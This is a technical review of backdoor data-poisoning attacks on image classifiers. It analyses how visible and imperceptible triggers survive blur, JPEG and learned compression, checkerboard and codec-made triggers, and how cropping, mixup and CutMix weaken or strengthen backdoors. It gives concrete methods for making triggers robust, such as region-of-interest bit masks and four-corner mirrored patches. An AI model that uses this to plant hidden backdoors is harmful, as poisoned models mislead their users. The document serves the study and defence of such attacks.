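A 3-by-3 median filter removes a single bright pixel, such as the one Gu and colleagues used on handwritten digits, from an even background, because the pixel is only one of the nine values in any window. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 would leave a spot with about 16% of the pixel's contrast. On a plain 3-by-3 square away from the image border, the median filter removes only the four corner pixels and leaves the other five at full contrast.

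A 3-by-3 median filter leaves a one-pixel checkerboard unchanged on a flat background, even though the pattern has the highest frequency possible. A window centred on a light pixel contains five light pixels and four dark ones, so the median is light, and a window centred on a dark pixel gives a dark median for the same reason. Texture in a real photograph would upset some of these five-to-four majorities.

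### Visible triggers after blur, compression and noise

Large, visible objects contain much low-frequency information, so they should survive most of this processing. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested wearable triggers in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. They used these 224-by-224-pixel photographs to adapt pretrained face-recognition networks.

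Six of the seven trigger objects activated the backdoor at least 98% of the time on one network, VGG16, when a quarter of the training photographs contained the trigger. The exception was the earrings, which hung beside the face, in an area that had little influence on the networks' predictions. Attackers would need a lot of access to the training data to poison that many photographs.

Wenger and colleagues then distorted the test photographs without changing the networks. They applied Gaussian blur with windows up to 40 pixels wide, JPEG compression from light to heavy, and random noise with a standard deviation of up to 60 brightness levels. The attack's success rate stayed high, even under several distortions that clearly reduced the networks' accuracy on ordinary faces. The sunglasses and bandana, the two largest objects, remained the most effective triggers. With some smaller triggers,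 both attack success and accuracy on ordinary faces fell as the distortion increased.

Larger triggers also survive noise better, because a network's filters combine information from many pixels. This benefit is separate from frequency, since noise does not remove any. If a feature of the trigger covers 1,000 pixels, averaging them reduces independent noise of 60 levels to about 2 (60/√1000), although a network does not compute a plain average.

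As in the noise tests on corner patches, damage to the pictures may have inflated the success rate. The face-recognition network that Pasquini and Böhme studied assigned almost every triggered face it misclassified to the target person. Wenger and colleagues' networks may have had the same bias.

Pasquini and Böhme usually saved each triggered photograph as a JPEG at quality 75. To test the effect of this step, they repeated their tests without the final save and compared the success rates for all their alterations to the trigger. Most differences were within one percentage point. With the unaltered trigger, compression lowered the success rate by 0.68 points. The original photographs were already JPEG files, so the experiment measured only the effect of compressing the trigger.

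This small effect casts doubt on JPEG as the cause of the peaks in success at shifts of multiples of 8 pixels. If the final save had caused the peaks, omitting it should have flattened them, but it changed success rates by only about a point. JPEG seemed a plausible cause at first because a shift of 8 pixels leaves the square in the same position relative to the block boundaries, so JPEG rounds its detail in much the same way. After a shift of 3, each block contains a different slice of the pattern.

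Another possible cause is that the network shrinks its internal maps, as Azulay and Weiss described. After three halvings, neighbouring positions on the map are 8 image pixels apart, so a shift of 8 pixels moves the pattern by exactly one position. Pasquini and Böhme did not test this explanation. They found that sharpening or softening the trigger had little effect, and speculated that the network's convolutional layers might compensate for such filtering.

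More recent work on other tasks also finds that strong triggers still work after moderate compression. *BadDet+* (2026) describes attacks on object detectors, which both locate and name objects in a picture. JPEG compression weakened these attacks mainly at settings that also began to harm normal detection. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tested a method for detecting triggered images at JPEG qualities from 100 down to 20. One trigger apparently stopped activating its backdoor at quality 20, the strongest compression tested.

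### Fine and coarse checkerboards at 224 pixels

*Checkerboard* (2026) tests frequency more directly, on pictures of realistic size. The trigger makes alternate pixels lighter and darker by 16 of the 255 brightness levels. The researchers added it to 520 correctly labelled training images, 0.4% of a set covering 100 ImageNet classes, and trained a ResNet-18. Without any processing, the attack succeeded 83.8% of the time.

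They also tried a coarser board made of 2-by-2-pixel squares, which halves the frequency in each direction. The table gives percentage success rates for a trigger that was equally strong in training and testing.

| Processing | One-pixel board | Two-pixel board |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.5 | 80.3 | 60.5 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 12.5 | 55.6 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 9.7 | 53.3 |
| Average of 3 × 3 pixels | 50.2 | 55.6 |
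| Average of 5 × 5 pixels | 10.5 | 43.6 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 53.7 | 50.1 |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 0.2 | 40.8 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.1 | 20.7 |

Besides its lower frequency, the coarse board had the advantage of more poisoned images (650). The extra images could have made a large difference, since going from 460 to 520 poisoned images raised the fine board's success from 59.2% to 83.8%. But extra images alone cannot easily explain why the coarse board did worse than the fine board under the weakest blur and much better under the stronger ones. That change in ranking is what one would expect from its lower frequency.

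The blur used a window only 3 pixels wide, which cuts off the tails of the bell curve. On a flat background, σ = 1 leaves about 1% of the fine board and 20% of the coarse one, while σ = 2 leaves about 8% and 13%. Because of the cut-off window, more of the fine board remains at σ = 2, even though that is nominally the stronger blur. A full Gaussian blur at σ = 2 would leave almost none of it.

The difference between the two checkerboards is less clear under plain averaging. A 3-by-3 average leaves one-ninth of either pattern's contrast, and a 5-by-5 average leaves one twenty-fifth. Since the filter weakens both patterns equally, the coarse checkerboard's advantage under 5-by-5 averaging must come from something else, perhaps the additional poisoned images.

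Another test removed frequencies directly by applying the DCT to each whole image, setting a small square of the highest-frequency coefficients to zero and converting the image back. A 2-by-2 square contains 4 of the 50,176 coefficients in each channel of a 224-by-224 image. Removing it cut the fine board's success from 83.8% to 50.3%, which shows that a regular pattern can depend on a few frequencies even when it covers every pixel. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Removing a 16-by-16 square cut the fine board's success to 0.4%, while the coarse board still succeeded 30.7% of the time.

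The JPEG results are harder to reconcile with the arithmetic. On a flat block, the fine board has a coefficient of about 105 at the highest frequency. That would survive quantization at quality 50, where the step is 99, and at quality 85, where it is about 30. Yet the attack almost never worked at either setting, and it did worse than after a blur that leaves 1% of the pattern. The software may have used different tables, or the network may have needed a more regular pattern than JPEG left in textured blocks. The attack also failed on CIFAR-10, succeeding less than 1% of the time at qualities from 50 to 85.

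It is also unclear whether these figures describe processing at test time alone. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was still 88.4% after 5-by-5 averaging, which severely blurs a 32-pixel-wide image. A network trained only on sharp images would probably do much worse, so the researchers may have filtered the training images as well. In that case, some success rates could be low because the network never learned the trigger.

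### Compression by neural networks

Learned codecs replace JPEG's fixed operations with trained networks. One network turns the picture into a compact set of numbers, the codec rounds them, and another network reconstructs the picture. Training determines which details survive, so we can't predict what will happen to a given trigger from a table of 64 quantization steps like JPEG's.

The choice of codec made little difference to the triggers that Li, Chen and Chen tested. They repeated their shared-compression test with three conventional codecs (JPEG, JPEG 2000 and BPG) and two more learned codecs. With a ResNet-18 classifier and CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64 pixels, WaNet's success rate stayed between 73% and 78% across all six codecs, and FTrojan's stayed between 11% and 13%.

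The classifier mattered far more than the codec. When ResNet-18 was replaced with MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for phones, WaNet succeeded only 14% to 17% of the time with the same six codecs. Evidently, enough of the warp remained for ResNet-18 to learn it, but not for MobileNetV2.

Codecs with similar averages can still keep different details. Li, Chen and Chen optimised a faint trigger to survive the learned codec Cheng-2020. It succeeded 67.5% of the time on pictures of traffic signs, but 11.1% of the time with another learned codec, ELIC.

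## Whether imperceptible triggers are more fragile than visible ones

Many researchers hold that an attacker must choose between a trigger that people can't see and one that survives processing. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Color Backdoor* (2023), for example, observe that attacks designed for visual stealth often give up robustness. The reasoning behind this view has five steps:

1. People fail to notice a trigger only if it changes the image weakly.
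2. A weak trigger that a network can still learn lies mostly in fine detail.
3. Compression, blurring and downscaling remove fine detail.
4. The network needs that detail to recognise the trigger.
5. Ordinary processing therefore disables imperceptible triggers and spares visible ones.

The arithmetic of JPEG compression and blurring supports the claim that processing removes faint, fine patterns. The claims about weakness, frequency and what the network needs have less support. The argument also does not cover triggers that fail because their position in the image has changed.

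### How weak an imperceptible trigger has to be

A trigger can be weak at each pixel and still strong over the whole image, because a network can add up small changes from many pixels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues calculated this effect for their mirrored random pattern, which raises or lowers each colour value by m levels. They modelled the network as a single artificial neuron that compares the image with the pattern, and found that it detects the trigger with this probability:

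1 − Q( (m/2) × √(M/C) )

M is the number of colour values the trigger changes, and C is a constant that depends on the brightness of typical images. Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 image, so a trigger covering the whole larger image can be one-seventh (1/√49) as strong at each pixel as one covering the smaller image and be just as easy to detect.

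This model treats neighbouring pixels as independent, but in photographs they are not, so it indicates only the trend. Wang, Zhao and colleagues changed pixel values by 4 levels on CIFAR-10 and by 3 levels on traffic-sign images 224 pixels wide. With 5% of the training images poisoned, both triggers succeeded more than 95% of the time on ResNet-18. Most robustness experiments use images 32 or 64 pixels wide, where a faint trigger covers few pixels, so their results may overstate how fragile such triggers are at realistic image sizes.

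### Why faint triggers tend to use fine detail

Brightness in photographs usually changes gradually, so a faint patch of smooth shading looks much like the shading that is already there. A faint pattern that alternates at every pixel has less to compete with. *Checkerboard* expresses this as the separation between clean images and the same images with a trigger:

separation = (α²/2) × δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Here δ is the trigger pattern, α is its strength, and Σ is a covariance matrix that describes how pixel values vary together in natural images. The inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives the most weight to the patterns that vary least across those images. Zeng, Park and colleagues note in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) that the average spectrum of natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency. If image variation follows that rule, a wave with four times the frequency contributes 16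 times as much separation at the same strength.

An attacker without training images can't measure Σ. *Checkerboard* instead assumes that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a pattern of +1s and −1s scores higher when more neighbouring pairs differ. A one-pixel checkerboard scores highest because every neighbouring pair differs.

The researchers compared several patterns on CIFAR-10, using 20 poisoned images with correct labels and a strength of 10 levels. The one-pixel checkerboard succeeded 95.7% of the time. A checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel squares, in which about half the neighbouring pixel pairs differ, succeeded 33.9% of the time. They also estimated Σ from the CIFAR-10 training images and searched numerically for the best brightness pattern. The pattern they found resembled an irregular one-pixel checkerboard and succeeded 93.5% of the time, so the preference for fine detail does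 not come only from the assumption about neighbours.

In other cases, however, separation predicts success poorly. When the numerical search could also use colour, its best pattern succeeded only 10.2% of the time. One-pixel stripes and random black-and-white noise have about the same neighbour score as the 2-by-2 board, since about half their pairs differ. Vertical stripes succeeded 84.0% of the time, horizontal stripes 58.4% and the noise 4.2%. The noise has plenty of high-frequency content, so fine detail alone does not make a trigger easy to learn.

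An attacker can also make up for a coarser pattern by poisoning more images. With 100 poisoned images instead of 20, the 2-by-2 board succeeded between 51% and 71% of the time after blurs that cut the one-pixel board's success rate almost to zero. Doubling the 2-by-2 board's strength at test time raised its success rate to at least 98%. A faint trigger can therefore work without high frequencies, although they let an attacker poison fewer images.

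### Visible triggers contain fine detail too

Zeng and colleagues compared the average frequency content of clean and triggered images, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 larger photographs of faces. They examined a white square, a watermark, a blended cartoon, faint, optimised noise and several other triggers. Every trigger added strong high-frequency components, whether or not people could see the trigger itself.

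Triggers leave traces in an image's frequency content for different reasons. A small patch has sharp edges, blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike, and optimised faint noise consists mainly of fine detail. These traces were consistent enough that a detector using them caught 98.5% of triggered images on average, even though it had not been trained on any of these triggers.

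If an imperceptible trigger is more fragile than a visible one, the reason is therefore how much of it remains once the fine detail is gone, not the presence of high frequencies. A white square leaves a bright spot, while faint noise may leave almost nothing.

Zeng and colleagues also built a faint trigger with no noticeable high-frequency content. Starting from a blank pattern, they repeatedly calculated small changes that pushed a trained classifier towards the target class, and smoothed each change with a low-pass filter before adding it. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the smooth trigger succeeded 97.3% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by only one percentage point, to 84.5%.

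Smoothing a pattern chosen without this search worked less well. Five random patches and ordinary pictures, each put through a low-pass filter, succeeded 75.5% of the time on average and lowered clean accuracy to 76.3%. Smooth, effective triggers therefore exist but are harder to find than detailed ones.

*Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses a low-pass filter as its trigger, which removes fine detail from the image instead of adding a pattern. Further blurring can't restore the missing detail, so it can't remove this trigger the way it removes faint noise. The attack works with 1% of the training images poisoned.

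Because the design lets filters over a range of strengths activate the backdoor, a photograph blurred for innocent reasons might set it off. If the victim heavily blurred every training image, clean and poisoned images would become hard to tell apart, and the network might never learn the trigger.

Other designers keep the added pattern but choose frequencies that are meant to withstand processing. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) describes a trigger that is too weak for people to notice and uses frequencies selected to withstand filtering. In *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found FTrojan's trigger vulnerable to blurring, noise and JPEG compression. Their own attack, which targeted image-compression networks rather than classifiers, resisted such processing better once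 they chose less sensitive frequencies and trained on processed images.

### Three invisible attacks after shared compression

The shared-compression experiment by Li, Chen and Chen is the most direct test of whether existing invisible triggers survive compression. The table gives the triggers' attack success rates in per cent with the learned codec Mbt-2018 on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) and CelebA (celebrity faces).

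| Dataset and network | FTrojan | BppAttack | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 12.5 | 44.2 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 10.7 | 13.1 | 16.7 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 30.6 | 42.3 | 72.3 |
| GTSRB, MobileNetV2 | 16.1 | 22.8 | 60.8 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 79.0 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 29.4 | 31.9 | 77.4 |

Some of these figures may represent complete failure, since a CIFAR-10 classifier with no backdoor can score about 10% when target-class images are counted. The baseline could be higher on CelebA, which the researchers divided into eight classes of unequal size. In the version that *Checkerboard* describes, one class holds 28% of the training images. If that class was the target, a success rate near 30% may mean that the trigger had no effect.

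WaNet did best in every row, probably because some of its smooth warp remains visible in larger shapes after the finest detail is lost. But Li, Chen and Chen followed the original designs and poisoned 5% of the training images for FTrojan, 10% for WaNet and 20% for BppAttack. A low poisoning rate might partly explain FTrojan's weakness, but it can't explain BppAttack's.

They also tested two clean-label attacks on GTSRB with ResNet-18. Narcissus, which optimises a single faint noise pattern for the target class, succeeded 17.3% of the time, and SAA 10.0%. Compression may not be the only cause of these low rates. In *Checkerboard*'s comparison, which involved no compression, Narcissus succeeded only 11.4% of the time on CIFAR-100 with 50 poisoned images.

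This comparison did not include an ordinary visible patch. Its results show that several imperceptible triggers are fragile under compression, but they do not show whether visible triggers would have done better with the same codec.

### Giving the lost detail back

If these attacks fail because compression discards the trigger's fine detail, preserving that detail should make them work again. Li, Chen and Chen tested this with region-of-interest coding, which many codecs support. The sender uses more bits for chosen areas of a picture so that they keep more detail, and the receiver decodes the file as usual.

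The researchers calculated where to spend the extra bits from each triggered image xₚ:

mask = normalised average of | F⁻¹( h( F(xₚ) ) ) |

F is the Fourier transform, which splits the image into waves of different frequencies. The function h keeps only the high frequencies, and F⁻¹ converts them back into an image. The average is over the three colour channels. The mask is highest where the triggered image has the most fine detail, and the encoder uses the most bits there.

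On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this raised FTrojan's success rate from 12.5% to 94.9%, BppAttack's from 44.2% to 96.2% and WaNet's from 77.6% to 98.4%. The two clean-label attacks reached lower success rates, with Narcissus rising from 17.3% to 50.3% and SAA from 10.0% to 45.2%.

The uneven spread of bits could itself act as a trigger if only poisoned images had it. To prevent this, Li, Chen and Chen compressed each clean image with a mask taken from a randomly chosen poisoned one. They tested this precaution by removing parts of the attack. The table gives success rates in per cent.

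| Attack | Trigger and mask | Mask only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 83.8 | 42.1 | 0.4 |
| BppAttack | 85.0 | 48.0 | 0.9 |
| WaNet | 93.9 | 40.8 | 0.9 |

Li, Chen and Chen conclude that their method mainly revives the original trigger. The drop of 37 to 53 points without that trigger shows that it matters. But the mask alone still activated the backdoor more than 40% of the time, so the precaution did not fully work.

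A likely reason is that borrowed masks don't fit the pictures they are applied to. A poisoned image of one sign gets extra bits along its own edges, while a clean image gets them along the edges of a different sign. The network could learn to associate extra detail along an image's own edges with the target label. Some of the recovery would then come from a new trigger that the mask created, and the jump from 12.5% to 94.9% would overstate how much of FTrojan's original signal came back.

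A second round of compression provides further evidence that the revived attack depends on fine detail. On GTSRB, JPEG at quality 75 cut the revived FTrojan's success from 89.3% to 17.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 93.1%. The extra bits had preserved the detail through the first codec but had not made it more robust to the second.

### A trigger made by the codec

Li, Chen and Chen's other strategy, the Compression-Adapted Attack, produces an imperceptible trigger that survives compression well. The attacker compresses each poisoned image with a checkerboard mask that gives alternate squares more bits, rather than adding a pattern to the pixels. After decoding, those squares are slightly sharper than their neighbours. Clean images go through the same codec with bits spread evenly.

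With ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate, this attack succeeded 100% of the time on all three datasets, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of a backdoor-free model's. At a 2% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, it still succeeded 98.9% of the time.

The change was also hard to see. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measures how closely two images match:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀( 255 / typical pixel error )

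The attack's PSNR was 37.4 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square pixel error of about 3.4 levels out of 255. It scored 52.4 in a test with human inspectors, compared with 8.3 for a visible patch, where a higher score means a stealthier attack.

The sharper squares in this trigger contain more high-frequency detail, but only the coarse pattern of which squares are sharper stays the same from image to image. Processing can remove some detail from every square and still leave that pattern detectable, so the network does not need the fine detail itself to recognize this trigger.

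Li, Chen and Chen compressed the decoded GTSRB images again with JPEG to see how far this robustness extends. They tried a mask that divides the image into 64 squares and another that divides it into 4. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Trigger | No second compression | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived FTrojan | 89.3 | 25.6 | 17.9 | 10.8 |
| 64-square mask | 100 | 96.6 | 88.9 | 73.3 |
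| 4-square mask | 100 | 97.1 | 95.7 | 79.6 |

Compression at quality 50 weakened the attack without stopping it and lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 9 points. The coarser mask did better at every setting. When the researchers blurred all the training images over a 7-by-7-pixel window, the coarser mask succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the finer mask.

Coarser squares are easier for software to detect, however. The researchers trained a simple linear detector on the frequency content of clean and poisoned images. Its balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, was 86.9% on the 4-square mask, 71.0% on the 64-square mask and 58.7% on the revived FTrojan. A defender who knows the pattern can therefore find many poisoned images that people would miss. The detector worked less well on a pattern it had not seen. When trained on the 64-square mask, it reached only 60.5% on the 4-square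 one.

The attack requires control over how the poisoned files are encoded, but not over how the clean ones are. When Li, Chen and Chen replaced all the clean training images with uncompressed ones, the attack's success rate stayed at 100%. This test is easier than it may appear, because any trace of compression then distinguishes poisoned images from clean ones.

### Nine triggers under movement and JPEG

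Jiang and colleagues put visible and inconspicuous triggers through the same processing, which allows a more direct comparison. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images without this processing and applied it only to the test images. The methods included ShrinkPad-2 and JPEG compression at quality 75. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Trigger | No change | ShrinkPad | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
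| Visible patch (BadNets) | 100.0 | 75.2 | 41.6 |
| Blended picture | 96.0 | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| Pattern that differs for each image | 98.8 | 32.7 | 49.7 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 96.1 | 57.1 | 13.1 |
| Artificial reflection | 92.5 | 93.5 | 44.6 |
| Changes to a few pixels | 77.6 | 43.3 | 35.1 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.9 | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Photo filter | 99.1 | 92.6 | 23.2 |
| Colour shift | 97.6 | 93.6 | 96.9 |

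Visibility is a poor predictor of how the triggers rank in the table. The faint noise did worst in both tests and the visible patch did much better, which fits the argument that imperceptible triggers are more fragile. But the colour shift did better than the patch in both tests, and the photo filter did worse than the patch under JPEG even though it changes the look of the whole picture.

The colour shift adds the same amount to every pixel, so its frequency is zero. At JPEG quality 75, changing a block's brightness by one level usually moves its zero-frequency coefficient by one quantization step. A faint colour shift therefore survives compression that would round a fine pattern of the same strength to zero.

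Jiang and colleagues limited the colour shift with three image-similarity scores, and they argue that people who haven't seen the original image won't notice it, though someone with both images side by side might. The comparison doesn't hold visibility equal across the nine triggers, so it can't show how much robustness each gains for a given loss of stealth.

WaNet's 13.1% looks inconsistent with its results under shared compression. When Li, Chen and Chen applied JPEG to every CIFAR-10 image, WaNet succeeded 73.3% of the time on ResNet-18. The experiments differ in several ways, including image size, but the training images stand out. Jiang and colleagues' network learned the warp from sharp images and was then tested on compressed ones, whereas Li, Chen and Chen's network learned the compressed version. Compression apparently changes WaNet's trigger more than it erases it. FTrojan succeeded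 only 10.8% of the time under shared JPEG compression, which suggests that little of its trigger remained to learn.

An imperceptible trigger can also survive many kinds of alteration. Hou and colleagues used a neural network to hide a greyscale target-class picture inside another photograph. They rated an attack as strong if it still succeeded more than half the time on CIFAR-10. Theirs met this threshold after flipping, rotation, shrinking with padding, cropping with resizing, and noise or blurring, while WaNet fell short after rotation and after noise or blurring. The threshold is lenient, but the faint noise in Jiang and colleagues' comparison would have fallen far below it.

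There is less evidence on ISSBA, which hides a text string in each image. Li, Chen and Chen list it among the invisible attacks that overlook compression, but did not test it. Its robustness should depend on how its designers train the network that hides the text. If they compress images during training, the network can learn to put the text in parts of the picture that survive compression. Results for WaNet or FTrojan therefore can't replace a test of ISSBA.

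### Fragility to movement and fragility to lost detail

When a corner patch fails after a shift of 2 or 3 pixels, it has lost no detail. It fails because the network learned the patch in one position, regardless of whether people can see it. A photo filter still works when the picture shifts, but JPEG compression weakens it. The table shows sensitivity to position and to loss of detail separately for the triggers with enough evidence to judge.

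| Trigger | Movement | Loss of fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| Patch always in one corner | Fragile | Often robust, with mixed results under JPEG |
| Faint optimised noise | Fragile | Fragile |
| WaNet's warp | Mostly robust, but not to rotation | Fragile if only test images change |
| FTrojan's added frequencies | Not compared here | Fragile |
| One-pixel checkerboard | Not compared here | Fragile except under the weakest blur |
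| Photo filter | Robust | Fragile under JPEG |
| Colour shift | Robust | Robust |
| Hidden greyscale picture | Robust | Robust to noise and blurring |
| Uneven compression | Not compared here | Mostly robust |

The size of a trigger's features affects how well it survives small shifts and loss of detail. Moving a one-pixel checkerboard sideways by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, and moving it by two pixels restores the pattern. A pattern made of squares 14 pixels wide, like the one Wang, Zhao and colleagues used on traffic signs, still mostly overlaps its old position after a shift of one or two pixels, and a light blur leaves most of it intact. Making a faint pattern coarser can therefore protect it against both kinds of change.

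ShrinkPad moves the trigger, but shrinking the image also mixes neighbouring pixels and removes some detail, so either effect could explain the drop to 12.2% for faint noise in Jiang and colleagues' test. Flipping is a better test of movement because it rearranges pixels without mixing them. It almost completely disabled the optimised noise pattern in the 2020 study of trigger location, so movement alone can defeat a trigger of that kind.

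## Augmentation during training, as a defence and as a help to the attacker

Corner-patch and faint-noise triggers fail when they move because the network learned them in one fixed place. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images does the same to any trigger they contain, so the network instead sees the trigger in many positions, though some crops remove part or all of it.

Augmentation during training can weaken or strengthen a backdoor. If it damages or removes the trigger in some copies of an image, the network has less to learn from, and the backdoor may never form. But augmentation can also move the trigger without damaging it, which teaches the network to respond to the trigger in more positions and can make the backdoor harder to disable after training. The outcome depends on how much of the trigger a typical copy keeps and on how many images the attacker can poison.

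Both effects require the attacker to add the trigger before the program augments the image, as a data-only attacker must.

### A 3-by-3 patch under random cropping

The usual augmentation for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel border to each 32-by-32 image, making it 40-by-40, and then crops a random 32-by-32 square. The square can start at any of 9 columns and 9 rows, so there are 81 possible crops.

If the columns of the padded image are numbered from 0 to 39, the photograph fills columns 4 to 35, and a 3-by-3 patch in its bottom-right corner fills columns 33 to 35. A crop that starts at column d contains columns d to d + 31, so d determines how much of the patch's width remains.

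| Starting column | Last column in the crop | Patch columns kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 31 or 32 | 0 |
| 2 | 33 | 1 |
| 3 | 34 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 35 to 39 | 3 |

The patch keeps its full width for 5 of the 9 starting columns and its full height for 5 of the 9 starting rows, so it is whole in 25 of the 81 crops (31%). At least part of it remains for 7 columns and 7 rows, or 49 crops, so it is partly cropped out in 24 and completely absent in 32.

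Only the crop that starts at column 4 and row 4 leaves the patch in its original position. The other 24 crops that keep the patch whole shift it by up to 4 pixels along each axis. A random left-right flip then mirrors half of all copies, so on average only 1 copy in 162 shows the patch exactly as the attacker placed it.

Augmented copies that have lost the patch affect the two main kinds of attack differently. If the attacker changed the label, such a copy is just a mislabelled image, such as a horse labelled "bird". In a clean-label attack, it is a correctly labelled bird, which helps the network learn what birds look like. It is already hard to make the network use the patch in a clean-label attack, and these copies make it harder.

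### A patch in every corner

Turner and colleagues found that flips and crops made their one-corner clean-label trigger ineffective, even though their crops were milder than those in the example. They describe the crops as random crops of 2 pixels. If that means a 2-pixel border, there are 25 possible crops. Nine keep the whole patch, and the other 16 keep at least one of its pixels.

They solved this by copying the patch into all four corners, mirrored so that a left-right flip leaves the trigger unchanged. With a 4-pixel border, a crop keeps the full width of the right-hand patches if it starts at column 4 or later, and of the left-hand patches if it starts at column 4 or earlier. Every crop therefore keeps the full width of the patches on at least one side and, by the same reasoning, the full height of those at the top or bottom. Of the 81 crops, 64 contain one whole patch, 16 contain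 two and one contains all four.

Turner and colleagues compared the two triggers with "frog" as the target class. Without augmentation, the triggers performed about equally well, so the extra patches alone gave little advantage. The four-corner trigger performed better with augmentation than without it.

They suggest that augmentation makes the photographs harder to classify, so the network relies more on the trigger. Greater tolerance of altered triggers can't directly explain the gain, because the test images contained unaltered triggers. The experiment therefore shows that augmentation can help an attacker, but not that it makes the backdoor more robust.

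The researchers then made the four-corner trigger much fainter, changing pixel values by only 16 levels, and trained with augmentation. The attack worked with at least 300 poisoned images (0.6% of the training set). For every target class where the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, using the full-strength trigger in the test images raised success to nearly 100%.

An attacker can't count on the victim leaving augmentation out, since it raised clean accuracy from 87% to 92% in these experiments.

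### When a single patch is enough

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) also found that augmentation harms attacks with a single patch. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, they rebuilt several attacks in a common test framework. Without augmentation, a version of Turner and colleagues' attack that used one corner patch succeeded 86% of the time, and another clean-label attack, which uses a patch only at test time, succeeded 69% of the time. Flips and random crops greatly reduced both rates.

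A larger patch and more poisoned images can overcome augmentation. In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 4-pixel padding, random crops, left-right flips and slight rotations. Their trigger was a 5-by-5 patch in the bottom-right corner. When they poisoned 10% of the labelled images and changed those images' labels, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. A clean-label version that poisoned half of the target class succeeded 99.6% of the time.

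The larger patch stays intact no more often than a 3-by-3 one, because any crop that removes the photograph's edge also cuts into a patch of either size. But a crop can remove at most 4 of the larger patch's 5 columns and 4 of its 5 rows, so part of it always remains. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this advantage from the effect of the many poisoned images.

### Mixup, cutout and CutMix

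Stronger augmentations erase parts of images or combine two images into one. Cutout blacks out a random rectangle and keeps the label. Mixup blends two images, xᵢ and xⱼ, and blends their labels, yᵢ and yⱼ, in the same proportion:

new image = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

new label = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The program draws λ at random between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.75 and the images show a truck and a deer, the result is a truck with a faint deer over it, labelled 75% truck and 25% deer.

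CutMix mixes the labels in the same way but pastes a rectangle from one image onto the other:

new image = M ⊙ xᵢ + (1 − M) ⊙ xⱼ

M is a grid of ones and zeros, with zeros inside the rectangle, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The rectangle's sides are √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so its share of the image's area equals the second image's share of the label. When λ is 0.75, the program pastes a 16-by-16 piece of the deer image onto the 32-by-32 truck image.

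In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested mixup and CutMix against a 4-by-4 patch on CIFAR-10. They added the patch to images of a randomly chosen target class, left the labels unchanged and trained a ResNet-18. They measured how often the model gave the target label to patched images from one other class. The table gives percentages, averaged over four runs.

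| Measure | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, all target images patched | 100 | 100 | 36 |
| Attack success, 10% of target images patched | 57 | 42 | 23 |
| Clean accuracy, all target images patched | 85 | 85 | 94 |
| Clean accuracy, 10% of target images patched | 94 | 95 | 95 |

The rise in clean accuracy from 85% to 94% is a return to normal performance. When every truck in the training set carries the patch, the network can identify trucks by the patch alone and may fail on trucks without it. A network that is 94% accurate on nine classes and always wrong on the tenth has an overall accuracy of about 85%, which matches the baseline. Turner and colleagues saw the same failure when they poisoned a whole class.

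### Why CutMix breaks the link and mixup does not

Mixup weakens the patch and the target label together. If every truck carries the patch, a blend that is 30% truck shows the patch at 30% strength and has a label that is 30% "truck", so the strength of the patch still perfectly predicts how much of the label is "truck". Borgnia and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the model can still associate the class with the patch.

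CutMix weights the labels by the area each image contributes, and the patch covers less than 2% of the image. Suppose a truck image has the patch in a corner, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from it onto a deer image. If the rectangles are placed at random as Borgnia and colleagues describe, about 78% miss the patch and about 12% contain all of it. Most of these mixtures therefore show part of a truck without the patch, so the network has to learn what trucks look like.

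When the program instead pastes part of a deer onto a truck, the patch usually survives whole, but the label may be mostly "deer". The patch then predicts the label poorly, so CutMix can weaken the backdoor even when it leaves the patch intact.

When only 10% of the trucks are patched, the network has many clean trucks to learn from. This is probably why even mixup lowered the attack's success in this setting, though less than CutMix did.

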